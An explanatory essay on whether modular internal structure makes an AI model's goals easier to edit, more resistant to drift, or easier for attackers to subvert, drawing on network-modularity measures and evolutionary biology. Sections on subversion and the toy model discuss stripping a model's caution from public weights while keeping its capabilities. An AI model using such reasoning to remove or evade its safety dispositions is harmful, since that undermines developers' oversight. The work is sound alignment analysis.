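# Does modular internal structure make an AI model's goals easier or harder to change?

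## What a module is and what it means to change a model's goals

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that interact strongly within themselves and weakly with each other. For example, liver cells interact mostly with other liver cells, and the liver as a whole exchanges blood and a limited set of signals with the rest of the body. Evolutionary biologists have long studied why living things are modular and whether modularity lets them adapt faster. More recently, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, took up the question for neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots. If whatever steers a model's choices sits in a separate part, a developer who finds a fault in that part might be able to fix it without changing the rest. The separation might also protect the part while the model learns other things,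 or help an attacker find which part to alter.

A module is a group of network parts that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest. The parts can be genes, neurons or larger pieces. Interaction strength is a matter of degree, so what counts as a module depends a good deal on how one measures it.

### Measuring modularity

The usual measure treats a system as a set of nodes joined by links. The physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced it in 2004, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, and it goes by the letter Q. Q takes a proposed division of the network into modules and compares the links inside those modules with the number expected by chance. In the notation of Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, the formula is

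Q = Σₛ [ lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)² ]

The sum runs over each module s. L is the number of links in the whole network, and lₛ is the number with both ends inside s. A node's degree is the number of links that touch it, and dₛ is the sum of the degrees of the nodes in s.

The first term is therefore the share of all links that fall inside the module. The second is the share that would be expected to fall there by chance. Every link has two ends, so the network has 2L ends, dₛ of them in module s. If every link were cut and the loose ends rejoined at random, the chance that both ends of a given link would land in s is about (dₛ/2L)². McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, call the sum of these second terms the "degree tax". Without this tax, the best division would always be to put everything into one module, which captures every link but scores 1 − 1 = 0 once the tax is subtracted.

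Suppose a network has six nodes arranged as two triangles, with one extra link joining a corner of the first triangle to a corner of the second, so L = 7. If each triangle is a module, it has three internal links and its nodes have degrees 2, 2 and 3, so lₛ = 3 and dₛ = 7. Each module contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.179, and Q is about 0.36. If the other two pairs of corners are also joined, L and each dₛ rise to 9, and Q for the same division falls to about 0.17. A division that cuts across the triangles can do worse than chance. In the original network, if a joined corner of one triangle trades modules with an unjoined corner of the other and all links stay the same, Q falls to about −0.08.

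McDiarmid and Skerman show that a division into k modules can never have a Q above 1 − 1/k. The limit for two modules is 0.5, so a Q of 0.36 is not as low as it may sound. Newman and Girvan put the usual range for networks with strong community structure at about 0.3 to 0.7.

One odd property of the score is that the highest-scoring division of a small piece of a network can depend on how much else the network contains. McDiarmid and Skerman prove that, in a network of L links, the highest-scoring division never splits a self-contained piece with fewer than √(2L) links. The two joined triangles have seven links in total. If they sit unattached in a network with at least 25 links, the highest-scoring division puts them in a single module, even though the triangles themselves haven't changed.

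A random network can also score high. Guimerà and colleagues considered a network of 200 nodes in which any two nodes had a 2% chance of a link. If the nodes are split into seven modules at random, each module will contain about 8 links. The best split into seven modules puts about 36 links in each, which gives a Q of roughly 0.49, higher than the score for the two triangles. There are so many ways to sort 200 nodes into seven groups that some are bound to score high by chance.

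For this reason, experimenters who want to compare networks often rescale the score:

Qm = (Q_real − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand)

Q_real is the best score found for the network. Q_rand is the average best score for comparable networks with randomly placed links, and Q_max is the score of the most modular network possible. The average random network thus has a Qm of 0, and the most modular network has a Qm of 1. For example, if comparable random networks average 0.49 and the maximum is 0.85, a network with a Q of 0.67 has a Qm of 0.5.

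### Separate wiring and separate jobs

Q and Qm describe structural modularity, which is separation in the wiring. Functional modularity, which is separation in what the parts do, matters more for changing a model's goals. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) lists an especially relevant property, separate modifiability, which means that damage to one module should not affect how another works.

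Béna and Goodman used a small artificial network to test whether the first kind of modularity guarantees the second. They built two clusters of 25 neurons, each with dense internal links, and allowed only a fraction p of the possible links between the clusters. Each cluster received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits, depending on whether both were odd, both were even, or one was odd and the other even. The clusters could divide the work by each identifying its own digit and sending the other a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

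For this design Q equals (1 − p)/2(1 + p), so the experimenters could set structural modularity anywhere from 0 to the maximum of 0.5. To measure specialisation, they trained a separate small network to read each digit out of a cluster's activity, disabled a cluster and recorded the loss in performance, and held one digit fixed while varying the other to see how much the cluster's activity changed with it. The three measures showed similar trends, and the clusters specialised only weakly even with Q above 0.4. In an earlier version of the experiment with 100 neurons per cluster, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, found that two of their three measures began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, where fewer than one in a hundred of the possible cross-links remained.

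Specialisation also depended on the task. It fell when the two digits tended to be the same, since knowing one digit already revealed much about the other. These results come from a toy network with two clusters, and the exact thresholds probably mean little for larger networks. They still show that modular-looking wiring is not enough to conclude that the modules do separate jobs.

### Inside a language model

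A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has many billions of them, and they stay fixed from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes from the text it is processing, and they change with every token. Making a lasting change to a model's goals normally means changing its parameters, although someone running the model can also alter its activations while it runs.

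*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the parts of a transformer, the design that underlies most language models, fit together. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers (GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96). Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, followed by a block of neurons that processes each position separately. The layers communicate only through a running total called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds its result to.

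In a large model, the residual stream holds thousands of numbers for each token, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some property varies. If a model has a direction for refusal, it tends to refuse more the further its activations lie along that line. A direction usually involves many neurons, each contributing a little.

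Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data, and developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. For each example, the procedure calculates how to change every parameter to make the wanted answer more likely, then changes them all slightly. Developers don't choose which layer will hold a trait such as honesty. According to *You Are What You Eat* (2025), current alignment methods shape the training data, and the data determine the model's internal structure only indirectly.

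Q is a poor tool for such a system. It needs a list of links, but weights can be positive or negative, large or tiny, so somebody has to choose a rule for converting them into links. One rule uses the size of the weights and another uses how often neurons fire together, and no rule is clearly the right one. Q can also count connections that have no effect because they cancel out. Suppose neuron A sends the same signal to B and C, and D adds what it gets from B and subtracts what it gets from C. All four weights are non-zero, so Q counts four links, yet A has no effect on D. Similarly, a large weight leading into a neuron that never fires can count as a strong link even though it has no effect.

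Modularity is even harder to measure from the weights in transformers. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model behaves exactly as before. The individual weights would be different, though, and a Q calculated from them might be too. Because all the layers share the residual stream, any layer can in principle read what any earlier layer wrote, so everything looks connected to everything else. But attention heads can write to separate subspaces of the stream (roughly, separate sets of directions) and never interact. Counting links could therefore miss a transformer's functional modularity, and a better test is to alter one part and see what else changes.

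### Goals, values and behaviours

A goal is an outcome that a system steers towards, taking another route if the first is blocked. It is often hard to establish whether a given language model has goals in this sense, and researchers have not settled what it would mean for a network to represent one explicitly. Values are easier to work with. A value is a disposition that shapes a model's choices across many situations, which makes it broader than a single behaviour such as refusing a request.

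In practice, it is easy to mistake a change in a model's behaviour for a change in its values. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. The refusal may come from a general concern for people's safety, which should also lead the model to warn a user about mixing two medicines or point out a dangerous fault in a bridge design. It may equally be a habit triggered by certain words. An experimenter who removes the refusal has changed a behaviour, but needs tests in quite different situations to find out whether a value has changed too.

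"Change" also covers several things. A local edit is a deliberate change to a small part of a model, meant to alter one behaviour and leave the rest alone. A developer might use one to stop a model from flattering its users. Drift is an unintended change in values caused by training for something else. For example, a company might fine-tune a model to write insurance letters and later discover that the model has become less candid. Subversion is a deliberate change to a model's values by someone the developer would not authorise, such as a person who downloads a model with public weights and removes its caution.

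A model can be easy to change in one of these ways and hard to change in another. For example, a value could be carried by a few parameters that are easy to find and edit, yet resist drift because unrelated training doesn't disturb them. Local edits and subversion are harder to separate, because they can be the same operation on the same weights. The network's structure doesn't depend on who has permission to change it, although a developer may know where to look while an attacker has to search.

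### Where the question comes from

Richard Ngo's *Emergent modularity and safety*, listed under October 2021 on the LessWrong forum's *Modularity* page, discusses modules that form during training without anyone designing them. Ngo argued that if structural modules match functional ones, researchers might find the region responsible for deception or for goal-directed agency, set its weights to zero, and retrain the model to recover any useful abilities lost with it. He called the evidence for such a match mixed. He also speculated about training a model to misbehave in limited ways so that the misbehaviour would collect in a removable module.

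*Selection Theorems* (McDougall, 2022) collects work from the 2022 AI Safety Camp by Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and a colleague who posted as Avery, mentored by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The team asked whether the goals inside agents are often submodules. They also asked whether, if not, one could find the conditions that favour modularity and use them to make agents evolve their goals as submodules, which would be easier to modify and control.

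The team sketched one possible use, in which developers would locate the goals of a weak, well-understood agent and freeze those parameters. The rest of the agent would then become far more capable through training that always favoured continued use of the frozen part. The team doubted that this would work. The proposal is meant to prevent drift, whereas Ngo's was for a kind of local edit, but both assume that the developer is the one altering the module. To learn what makes a network modular, the team turned to evolutionary biology, but it mostly failed to replicate one of the central experiments there.

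## Why modular networks evolve

Biologists often study evolution by simulating it. A typical simulation starts with a population of random networks, scores each one on a task, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats this for thousands of generations. If the task never changes, the result is usually a network in which most parts affect most others. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, explain that such networks far outnumber modular ones and usually score better. Even if the simulation starts from a modular network, the modules soon merge, because there are so many ways to add a link between two modules that one of them almost always raises the score.

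Living things are modular, and separate parts are easier to modify. Modularity therefore gives them more evolvability, the capacity to adapt quickly to a new demand through heritable variation. This benefit may not explain why they became modular, because natural selection acts on how well an organism does now. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, point out that evolvability helps only in the long run, so selection for it is at best indirect and may be too weak to account for the modularity seen in nature. Something else probably has to give modular networks a short-term advantage, or at least produce them.

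### Modularly varying goals

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005) that the missing condition for modularity to evolve was a changing environment. They evolved circuits to compute (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W). The circuits were made of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. XOR outputs 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so a correct circuit outputs 1 only when X differs from Y and Z differs from W.

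When the goal stayed fixed, the evolved circuits had a Qm of about 0.12, barely more modular than random networks. Kashtan and Alon then swapped the AND for an OR, and back again, every 20 generations. Qm rose to 0.54, and the circuits now had one module for each XOR and a third that combined the two answers. Kashtan and Alon called these changing tasks "modularly varying goals" because each new goal combines the same subtasks in a different way.

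After each switch, the population recovered in only about five generations. The solutions to the two goals differed by just two connections, since both XOR modules could stay as they were. In a non-modular circuit, the same gate often contributes to several functions, so turning the AND into an OR is likely to disturb the rest. The modular design needed more gates. In one pair of examples from these experiments, the modular circuit has 11 gates and the non-modular one has 10. Modularity also decayed within tens of generations once the goal stopped changing.

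Kashtan and colleagues report that populations starting from random circuits reached a perfect solution in fewer generations when the goals alternated than when the goal stayed fixed, and that the speed-up was larger for harder goals. The speed-up grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time needed under a fixed goal, so a goal that took 100 times as long would have a speed-up about 25 times as large.

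### A model small enough to solve by hand

Simulations like these show that modular networks can evolve, but they don't make it clear why. The 2009 model reduces the problem to a matrix A, a square table of numbers that turns a list of inputs v into a list of outputs Av. The entry aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link from input j to output i. In a modular matrix, each group of outputs depends only on its own group of inputs, so all the entries linking different groups are zero.

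A goal consists of an input v and the output u that it should produce. The fitness of a matrix is

F(A) = F₀ − ε Σ aᵢⱼ² − |Av − u|²

F₀ is the highest possible benefit. The last term is the squared distance between the actual output and the desired one. The middle term is a penalty for maintaining links, proportional to the sum of their squared strengths. ε is small because getting the output right matters much more than keeping this penalty low.

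If a two-by-two matrix must turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1), the entries in each row must add up to 1. Infinitely many matrices meet this goal, and the best is the one with the smallest penalty, which is ε times the sum of the squared entries. The identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), is the modular solution because each output depends only on its own input. Its penalty is 2ε. A matrix with ½ in all four places has a penalty of only 4 × ¼ε, or ε. Apart from a tiny correction for ε, this is the best network for the fixed goal, and it links every input to every output.

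Suppose we add a second goal, in which (1, −1) should produce (1, −1). The matrix of halves gives (0, 0), which has a squared error of 2. The first goal requires a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1 and the second requires a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1, so the first row must be (1, 0). By the same reasoning, the second row must be (0, 1), so the identity is the only matrix that meets both goals.

If the goals alternate very quickly, evolution responds to the average of the two fitness functions. Suppose ε is 0.01 and each goal applies half the time. The matrix of halves loses 0.01 in fitness from link costs and an average of 1 from errors, whereas the identity loses only 0.02 in total. The identity is not the best matrix for either goal alone. For the second goal alone, the best matrix has rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½), which is as tangled as the matrix of halves.

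The model also explains the speed-up. Kashtan and colleagues let each entry change in proportion to the slope of the fitness function. Under the first goal, the first row moves towards the line a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1 at a rate of 2(2 + ε), then along it towards (½, ½) at a rate of 2ε. With ε at 0.01, the second movement is about 200 times slower than the first, because changes along the line barely affect fitness. The line for the second goal crosses the first at right angles, so a direction that is flat under one goal is steep under the other. When the goals alternate, the population moves from one line to the other and soon reaches the point where they cross. The time needed to solve a fixed goal grows as 1/ε, but the time needed under alternating goals hardly depends on ε, so the speed-up is greater for harder problems.

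If one of the goals then becomes permanent, the matrix moves back along the line towards the tangled solution, on a timescale of about 1/ε. This matches the decay that Kashtan and Alon saw in their circuits.

The two-by-two case is somewhat special because any single goal of this size has a modular solution, but larger matrices behave in much the same way. In a three-by-three example, the best matrix for a fixed goal has a penalty of 3.7ε, while alternating goals lead to a modular matrix with a penalty of 5ε. If the two goals' modular solutions differ slightly, the matrix still becomes modular, then shifts back and forth between them.

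When networks evolve under alternating goals, what the goals have in common matters more than the alternation itself. Two randomly chosen goals usually have no joint solution, and a population that alternates between them ends up bad at both. If the goals share a non-modular solution, evolution finds it quickly. Alternating goals therefore favor whatever structure can solve all of them, and that structure is modular only if the goals break up into the same parts.

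### Evidence from bacteria

If changing goals make networks modular, species from changeable habitats should have more modular networks than species from stable ones. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, tested this in 117 species of bacteria. In a metabolic network, the nodes are chemicals and the links are reactions that turn one into another. Parter and colleagues ranked six habitat classes from the most constant (inside a host's body) to the most variable (soil). Modularity, measured by Qm, rose with habitat variability (correlation 0.63).

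Species in variable habitats also tend to have larger metabolic networks, and the correlation fell to 0.24 after correction for network size. The species were also spread very unevenly across the six classes, with 105 in just three of them and only three species living in soil.

The same work also compares two related bacteria. *E. coli* moves between animal guts and the outside world, while *Buchnera* lives permanently inside aphids and supplies them with amino acids. Both make the amino acid histidine and purines, which are building blocks of DNA. The two pathways overlap, since each can turn the chemical PRPP into another called AICAR. *E. coli* keeps the pathways separate, probably because its surroundings sometimes supply only one of the products, so it needs to run only the other pathway. *Buchnera* always has to make histidine, so its purine pathway can rely on AICAR from the histidine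 pathway, and the two have partly merged. This looks a lot like what happened to the simulated circuits when their goal stopped changing, although it is only one case.

The broader pattern has not held up well. Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the analysis on 115 of the species. The rank correlation between modularity and habitat variability was 0.31 with an older database of metabolic reactions, but −0.03 with an updated one. The update had expanded the networks of species from the most constant habitats more than the others, so the original pattern may have come from gaps in the data. Takemoto instead found small differences in modularity associated with oxygen needs and growth temperature.

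Even if modularity and variety of habitat are correlated, the correlation would not show which causes which. *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures* suggests that bacteria with modular networks may adapt more easily and therefore spread into more kinds of habitat. *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks*, on the other hand, links modularity to the ability to live in many environments and suggests that separate modules may simply do some tasks better.

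Takemoto doesn't rule out an effect of habitat and argues that the six classes may be a poor measure of how much a habitat varies. A bigger problem is that the theory requires environments that vary modularly. A soil bacterium might face constant change without its problems sharing the same recurring parts. The bacterial data therefore give the theory little support, but they aren't strong evidence against it.

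### The failed replication

Kashtan and Alon also ran their experiment on small neural networks, and the AI Safety Camp team tried to repeat this version. The input was a "retina", a grid of pixels four wide and two high. A network had to report whether the left and right halves both contained a pattern of interest or, in the alternative task, whether at least one did. In the 2005 experiment, alternating between the two tasks produced networks with a separate module for each half.

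The team's networks stayed non-modular whether or not the goal alternated. Changing the mutation rate, the population size and the way parents were chosen made no difference. The team's experiment differed from Kashtan and Alon's in places, for instance by using a simpler rule for choosing parents, and the team had not yet tried the logic circuits. But if modularly varying goals were as general a cause of modularity as Kashtan and Alon suggested, such small differences shouldn't have mattered much.

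The team thought the repeated switch might be the cause. A population that faces the same change over and over may evolve tangled networks that handle that change well but would cope badly with any other. The team proposed drawing each new goal from a large set of goals that shared the same subtasks, and never using one twice. It also recognised that its simulation might just have been unable to find the modular solutions.

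Some evidence supports the duller explanation. Clune and colleagues used almost the same retina task, and alternating goals made their networks modular when the goals switched often enough. Their networks had the same opportunity to become fine-tuned to one switch. The 2005 result was therefore probably not specific to one piece of code. But it seems to depend on how the simulation works, so it is hard to know how far it extends to very different systems.

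### Connection costs

Clune and colleagues used the alternating goals as a comparison. Their main hypothesis was that networks become modular because links are a burden. Nerve fibres, for example, take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. A network under pressure to reduce that burden might lose the links it needs least, and these would often be the ones between groups of nodes working on separate problems.

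They tested this with the retina task and a goal that never changed. Each network had up to three layers of nodes between its inputs and its output, and answered all 256 possible patterns. In half of the runs, selection depended only on the share of correct answers. In the other half, it also favoured networks with less wiring, measured as the sum of the squared lengths of all the links. Wiring counted only 25% of the time, so that performance mattered more. Each kind of selection had 50 runs, with 1,000 networks per population and 25,000 generations.

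The median Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. These are raw scores, so they can't be compared directly with the Qm of 0.54 in the circuit experiment. The best division into modules put the left and right inputs in different modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. The median network evolved with the cost got every pattern right, while the median network evolved for performance alone got 98% right, perhaps because it had more links to tune.

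Clune and colleagues then searched for the best-performing network at each combination of modularity and amount of wiring. They found networks that performed perfectly across the whole range, which helps explain why selection for performance alone doesn't produce modules. Among the perfect networks with the least wiring, however, those with less wiring tended to be more modular. Selection for less wiring therefore pushes a population towards modular designs, even though nothing rewards modularity itself.

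Several control experiments support this explanation. A cost based on the number of links worked about as well as one based on their length. Scrambling the positions of the inputs made no significant difference, so the modules didn't arise merely because the left pixels sat near each other. Replacing the cost with a random number didn't increase modularity. Making mutations that remove links ten times as common as those that add them didn't increase it either, because selection for performance kept the extra links in place.

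The same group also tested how quickly the networks adapted to a new task. They took 50 networks evolved with a connection cost and 50 evolved without one, all already perfect at the "both" task, and evolved them on "either". The networks with a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to become perfect again, compared with 65 for the others. For networks switched from "either" to "both", the medians were 12 and 222.5. However, the connection cost still applied after the switch, and the networks evolved with it were smaller as well as more modular, so modularity may not be the only reason they adapted faster.

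Connection costs could help with the problem of short-run advantage, because an organism benefits immediately from having less wiring, and the resulting modules might later become useful for adaptation. Clune and colleagues suggest that connection costs could produce the first modules and that selection for evolvability could then strengthen them. In their experiments, combining a connection cost with alternating goals produced more modularity than either did alone.

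Whether a penalty on links favours modularity depends on how it is calculated. The 2009 matrix model also penalises links, but its penalty favours the tangled solution because it depends on the squared strength of each link. Two links of strength ½ therefore incur a smaller penalty than one link of strength 1. A fixed penalty for each link would favour the modular solution instead, because the identity matrix has two links and the matrix of halves has four. To make a network modular, the pressure has to remove links altogether, not just weaken them.

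Even a pressure to reduce wiring doesn't always increase modularity. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) describes networks evolved to predict chaotic systems. The best predictors all had modularity within a narrow band, and evolution reduced their wiring without moving them out of it. Béna and Goodman mention two attempts to produce modules in trained networks by penalizing connections. Both succeeded, but only after the researchers added a further constraint or training technique.

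### Specialisation

Many biological modules do jobs that hardly change. The genes that divide a fly's body into segments form a well-known module, and it seems unlikely that changes in the fly's environment keep making new combinations of segments useful. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) argue in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* that modules can also arise when the same set of genes has to behave differently in different parts of the body.

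The simulated networks each had ten genes that switched each other on and off. For 500 generations, selection favoured networks that settled into one particular pattern of active and inactive genes. For the next 1,500, it favoured networks that could produce both this pattern and a second one, depending on their starting state. Five genes had the same state in both patterns, and the other five differed.

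Modularity increased in most of the 200 populations. In one example, modularity (Qm) rose from −0.1 to 0.7, and the network divided into the five constant genes and the five changing ones. Links between these groups make it harder for one group to stay constant while the other changes. This is a form of pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits. When the two patterns differed in all ten genes, the networks still learned both but did not become more modular, because no genes had to stay constant and so there was no interference to remove.

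The modularity persisted for at least 10,000 more generations, and adding a third pattern increased it further. The circuits of Kashtan and Alon, by contrast, lost their modules soon after the goal stopped changing. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a gene network that must always be able to produce two patterns effectively has two goals at once, and the 2009 model treats rapidly alternating goals in the same way. In both cases, the pressure towards modularity lasts as long as the network has to meet several related demands.

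Soyer (2007), in *Emergence and maintenance of functional modules in signaling pathways*, simulated the evolution of signalling pathways, the chains of proteins that carry messages through a cell. At the start, a single receptor passed two signals to two output proteins. Under constant selection for a separate response to each signal, the pathway often split in two. It stayed split only while mutations that create new interactions between existing proteins were rare. If such mutations are common, they can reconnect the pathways faster than selection removes the links.

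### Mutation rules and by-products

Most simulations mutate a link by adding a random number to its strength. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) argues that real mutations are closer to multiplication. For instance, a mutation that weakens the bond between a protein and DNA tends to reduce the bond's strength by some proportion.

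The difference is easy to see with two numbers that must add up to 1. The evolved populations spread out along the line of possible solutions if mutations add random amounts, but gather near (1, 0) and (0, 1) if mutations multiply the numbers by random factors. Multiplying a number near zero by a moderate factor leaves it near zero, so weak links tend to stay weak. Links also tend to weaken when the multiplier is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, because one of each leaves a link at three quarters of its original strength.

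This pressure makes networks sparse, meaning they have few links. Sparse networks need not be modular, because the remaining links may be spread evenly. But Friedlander and colleagues found that when the goal itself splits into separate groups of inputs and outputs, mutations that multiply link strengths produce matching modules, even without a changing goal or a penalty for links. With mutations that add to link strengths, the networks reached the same goal but stayed tangled. Simulated evolution may therefore produce so many tangled networks partly because its mutations are unrealistic.

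The modules in these experiments correspond to parts of a task, but modules may also form without a task. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* distinguishes explanations in which modularity brings some advantage from those in which it is a side effect of how networks grow. Gene duplication is a common example of the second kind. When a gene is copied by accident, the copy starts out linked to the same neighbours as the original. The two then lose some links and diverge, but repeated copying can still leave clusters of nodes with many neighbours in common.

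*In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* describes a simulation that starts with two linked nodes and repeatedly copies a random node with all its links, then deletes links until the copy and the original share 90% of them. After 300 rounds the network is modular, even though the simulation involves no selection. The real protein networks in the paper were also much more modular than randomly rewired versions, but their modules had little biological significance.

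## When modularity makes a system easier to change

Complex organisms can be hard to improve because one mutation can affect many traits, which is called pleiotropy. A mutation that helps one trait may harm others, and the risk grows with the number of traits it affects. Suppose a mutation has an independent 20% chance of harming each additional trait it affects. If it affects one additional trait, it has an 80% chance of doing no harm, but if it affects ten, that chance falls to about 11%.

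Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, argued that organisms limit this risk by confining most pleiotropy to groups of traits that serve the same function. In their illustration, four traits serve one function and three serve another. Three genes mainly affect the first group, and three others mainly affect the second. A mutation in one gene may still change several traits, but these all contribute to the same function, so selection can improve that function without undoing earlier progress on the other. The separation doesn't have to be complete, as long as effects between the groups are weaker or rarer than effects within them.

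The main example is a fruit-fly gene called *eyeless*. When biologists switched it on in the wrong tissues, the flies grew extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae. These eyes had corneas, bristles, pigment and light-sensitive cells, and they responded electrically to light. The change altered where eyes grew but kept their parts in working order. A module like this shields other traits from a change and keeps together the parts that need each other.

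Wagner and Altenberg found the same pattern in attempts to evolve computer programs. In 1959, Friedberg mutated program code and selected the best results, but the mutations effectively randomised what the programs did. Koza had much more success in 1992 by exchanging whole branches of the tree diagrams that represent a program's structure. Both methods relied on random variation and selection, but only Koza's variations had a reasonable chance of producing something that worked.

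Biologists have not settled how far real genes follow this pattern. *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* reports that recent studies favour a modular model, in which genes with similar functions affect groups of related traits, over a universal one, in which any gene can affect any trait. The two models may be closer than they sound, because a mutation could affect every trait and still affect some far more than others (*Gene-level complexity explains genome-wide variation in the distribution of fitness effects*).

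### A smaller space to search

Modularity might also make a change easier to find. In a non-modular network, changing one function may require adjusting almost every parameter. If the change concerns only one module, and that module holds a tenth of the parameters, the search has a tenth of the dimensions. A blind search over a hundred on-off switches has about 10³⁰ possible settings to consider, compared with 1,024 for ten.

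Practical methods don't try every setting, so modularity speeds them up less. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, measures how the error changes with each parameter and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The AI Safety Camp team guessed that, close to a solution, the number of steps grows at a rate between the square root of the number of parameters and the number itself. If so, a search over a tenth as many parameters would be about 3 to 10 times as fast.

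Modularity may help evolution even less, because mutations occur at random. If a module holds a tenth of the parameters, nine in ten mutations land outside it and can't make the wanted change. Work on a classic model by the statistician R. A. Fisher also suggests that the benefit is modest. Fisher treated an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, and a mutation as a random step that helps only if it lands closer to the best point. H. A. Orr showed that adaptation in this model slows considerably as the number of traits grows, and called this the "cost of complexity". In *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, Welch and Waxman (2003) found that restricting each mutation to some of the traits reduced this slowdown only to a limited extent.

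### A toy model

The following toy model is an illustration rather than a result from the literature. Let V be a value, such as caution, and C a capability, such as skill at programming. Two parameters, a and b, determine both:

V = a + cb

C = b + ca

The coupling between the two traits, c, lies between 0 and 1. At c = 0, each parameter controls one trait, so the system has two separate modules. At c = 0.9, each parameter affects both traits almost equally.

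Suppose a developer wants to raise V by 1 without changing C. Each unit added to a would also raise C by c, so the developer has to lower b by c to compensate. This takes back c² of the gain in V. In total, a must rise by 1/(1 − c²) and b must fall by c/(1 − c²). The length of the combined step, measured as a straight line through the space of parameters, is

√(1 + c²) / (1 − c²)

Now suppose that someone trains the system to increase C and ignores V. Steepest-ascent training changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on C, so a rises by c for every 1 that b rises. C then gains 1 + c², and V gains c from each parameter, or 2c in total. V therefore moves by 2c/(1 + c²) for each unit that C gains.

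| Coupling c | Step needed to raise V by 1 with C fixed | Change in V when training raises C by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 7.08 | 0.99 |

The two effects grow at very different rates. At c = 0.5, the deliberate change needs a step only about 1.5 times as long as in the modular system, but ordinary training on C moves V by 0.8. A moderately tangled system can therefore be fairly easy to correct on purpose and still be very prone to drift.

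Low coupling protects V from accidental changes, but it also makes deliberate changes to V easier, for attackers as much as for developers. At c = 0, an attacker who wants to remove the system's caution while keeping its programming skill needs a step of length 1, and so does a developer who wants to restore the caution. At c = 0.9, both need a step of length 7.08.

Coupling gives much less protection against an attacker who doesn't mind damaging C. If C is free to change, the shortest step that moves V by 1 has length 1/√(1 + c²), which is 0.74 at c = 0.9. That step would lower programming skill almost as much as caution. Coupling therefore makes it hard to produce a reckless system that is still capable, but an attacker could still produce a broken one without much difficulty.

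Real networks have far more parameters, and the effects of changing them rarely add up this neatly, so only the general pattern is likely to carry over.

### Modules that match the change

Lee Altenberg, who had made the 1996 argument with Günter Wagner, later narrowed it considerably. Altenberg (2005), in *Modularity in Evolution*, proposed that the advantages attributed to modularity come from an alignment between the ways an organism tends to vary and the changes selection favours, rather than from modularity itself. Modules can make this alignment easier to achieve but can't guarantee it.

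In the toy model, whether modularity makes the system easier to change depends on the change required. To raise V and C by 1 each, the modular system has to raise both parameters by 1, which is a step of length 1.41. The tangled system, with c at 0.9, has to raise each parameter by only about 0.53, a step of length 0.74, because each parameter raises both traits. To raise V by 1 and lower C by 1, the modular system again needs a step of length 1.41, while the tangled system needs one of length 14.1.

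A non-modular network can make a particular change more easily than a modular one if it has become tuned to that change. The AI Safety Camp team suspected that this had happened in its failed replication. Modularity is more useful when nobody knows which trait will need to change next.

A module's boundary has to match the change a developer wants to make. Suppose a language model has a module for its manner towards users, which controls both flattery and kindness. A developer could use it to make the model blunter without affecting its arithmetic. But a developer who wants less flattery and the same amount of kindness would still have to separate the two inside the module. According to Wagner and Altenberg, Riedl similarly argued in 1975 that organisms adapt more easily when the organisation of their genes imitates the way their traits work together.

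A change to one module may also look more local than it is if it is tested only in familiar conditions. Kinsler, Geiler-Samerotte and Petrov studied mutations that had helped yeast adapt (*Fitness variation across subtle environmental perturbations reveals local modularity and global pleiotropy*). In conditions close to those in which they had arisen, the mutations seemed to affect only a few traits that mattered to fitness, but in less similar conditions other effects became important.

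Draghi and Wagner, in *Evolution of Evolvability in a Developmental Model*, simulated evolution under unpredictable changes. Each organism had two traits and two genes. Each gene was an arrow on a plane whose axes were the traits, and the sum of the two arrows gave the organism's position. Most mutations changed an arrow's length, but a few changed its direction, which altered how much the gene affected one trait relative to the other. The best position moved to a random place every 1,000 generations for a million generations.

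The angle between the arrows should average 45° if direction doesn't matter. When changes of direction were much rarer than changes of length, the populations spent most of their time at larger angles. A population with a wide angle can move towards a target in any direction, so it lasted longer before a mutant with a different angle took over. The populations didn't favour larger angles when the target stayed still. The toy model's parameters can also be drawn as arrows, which are 90° apart at c = 0 and 6° apart at c = 0.9.

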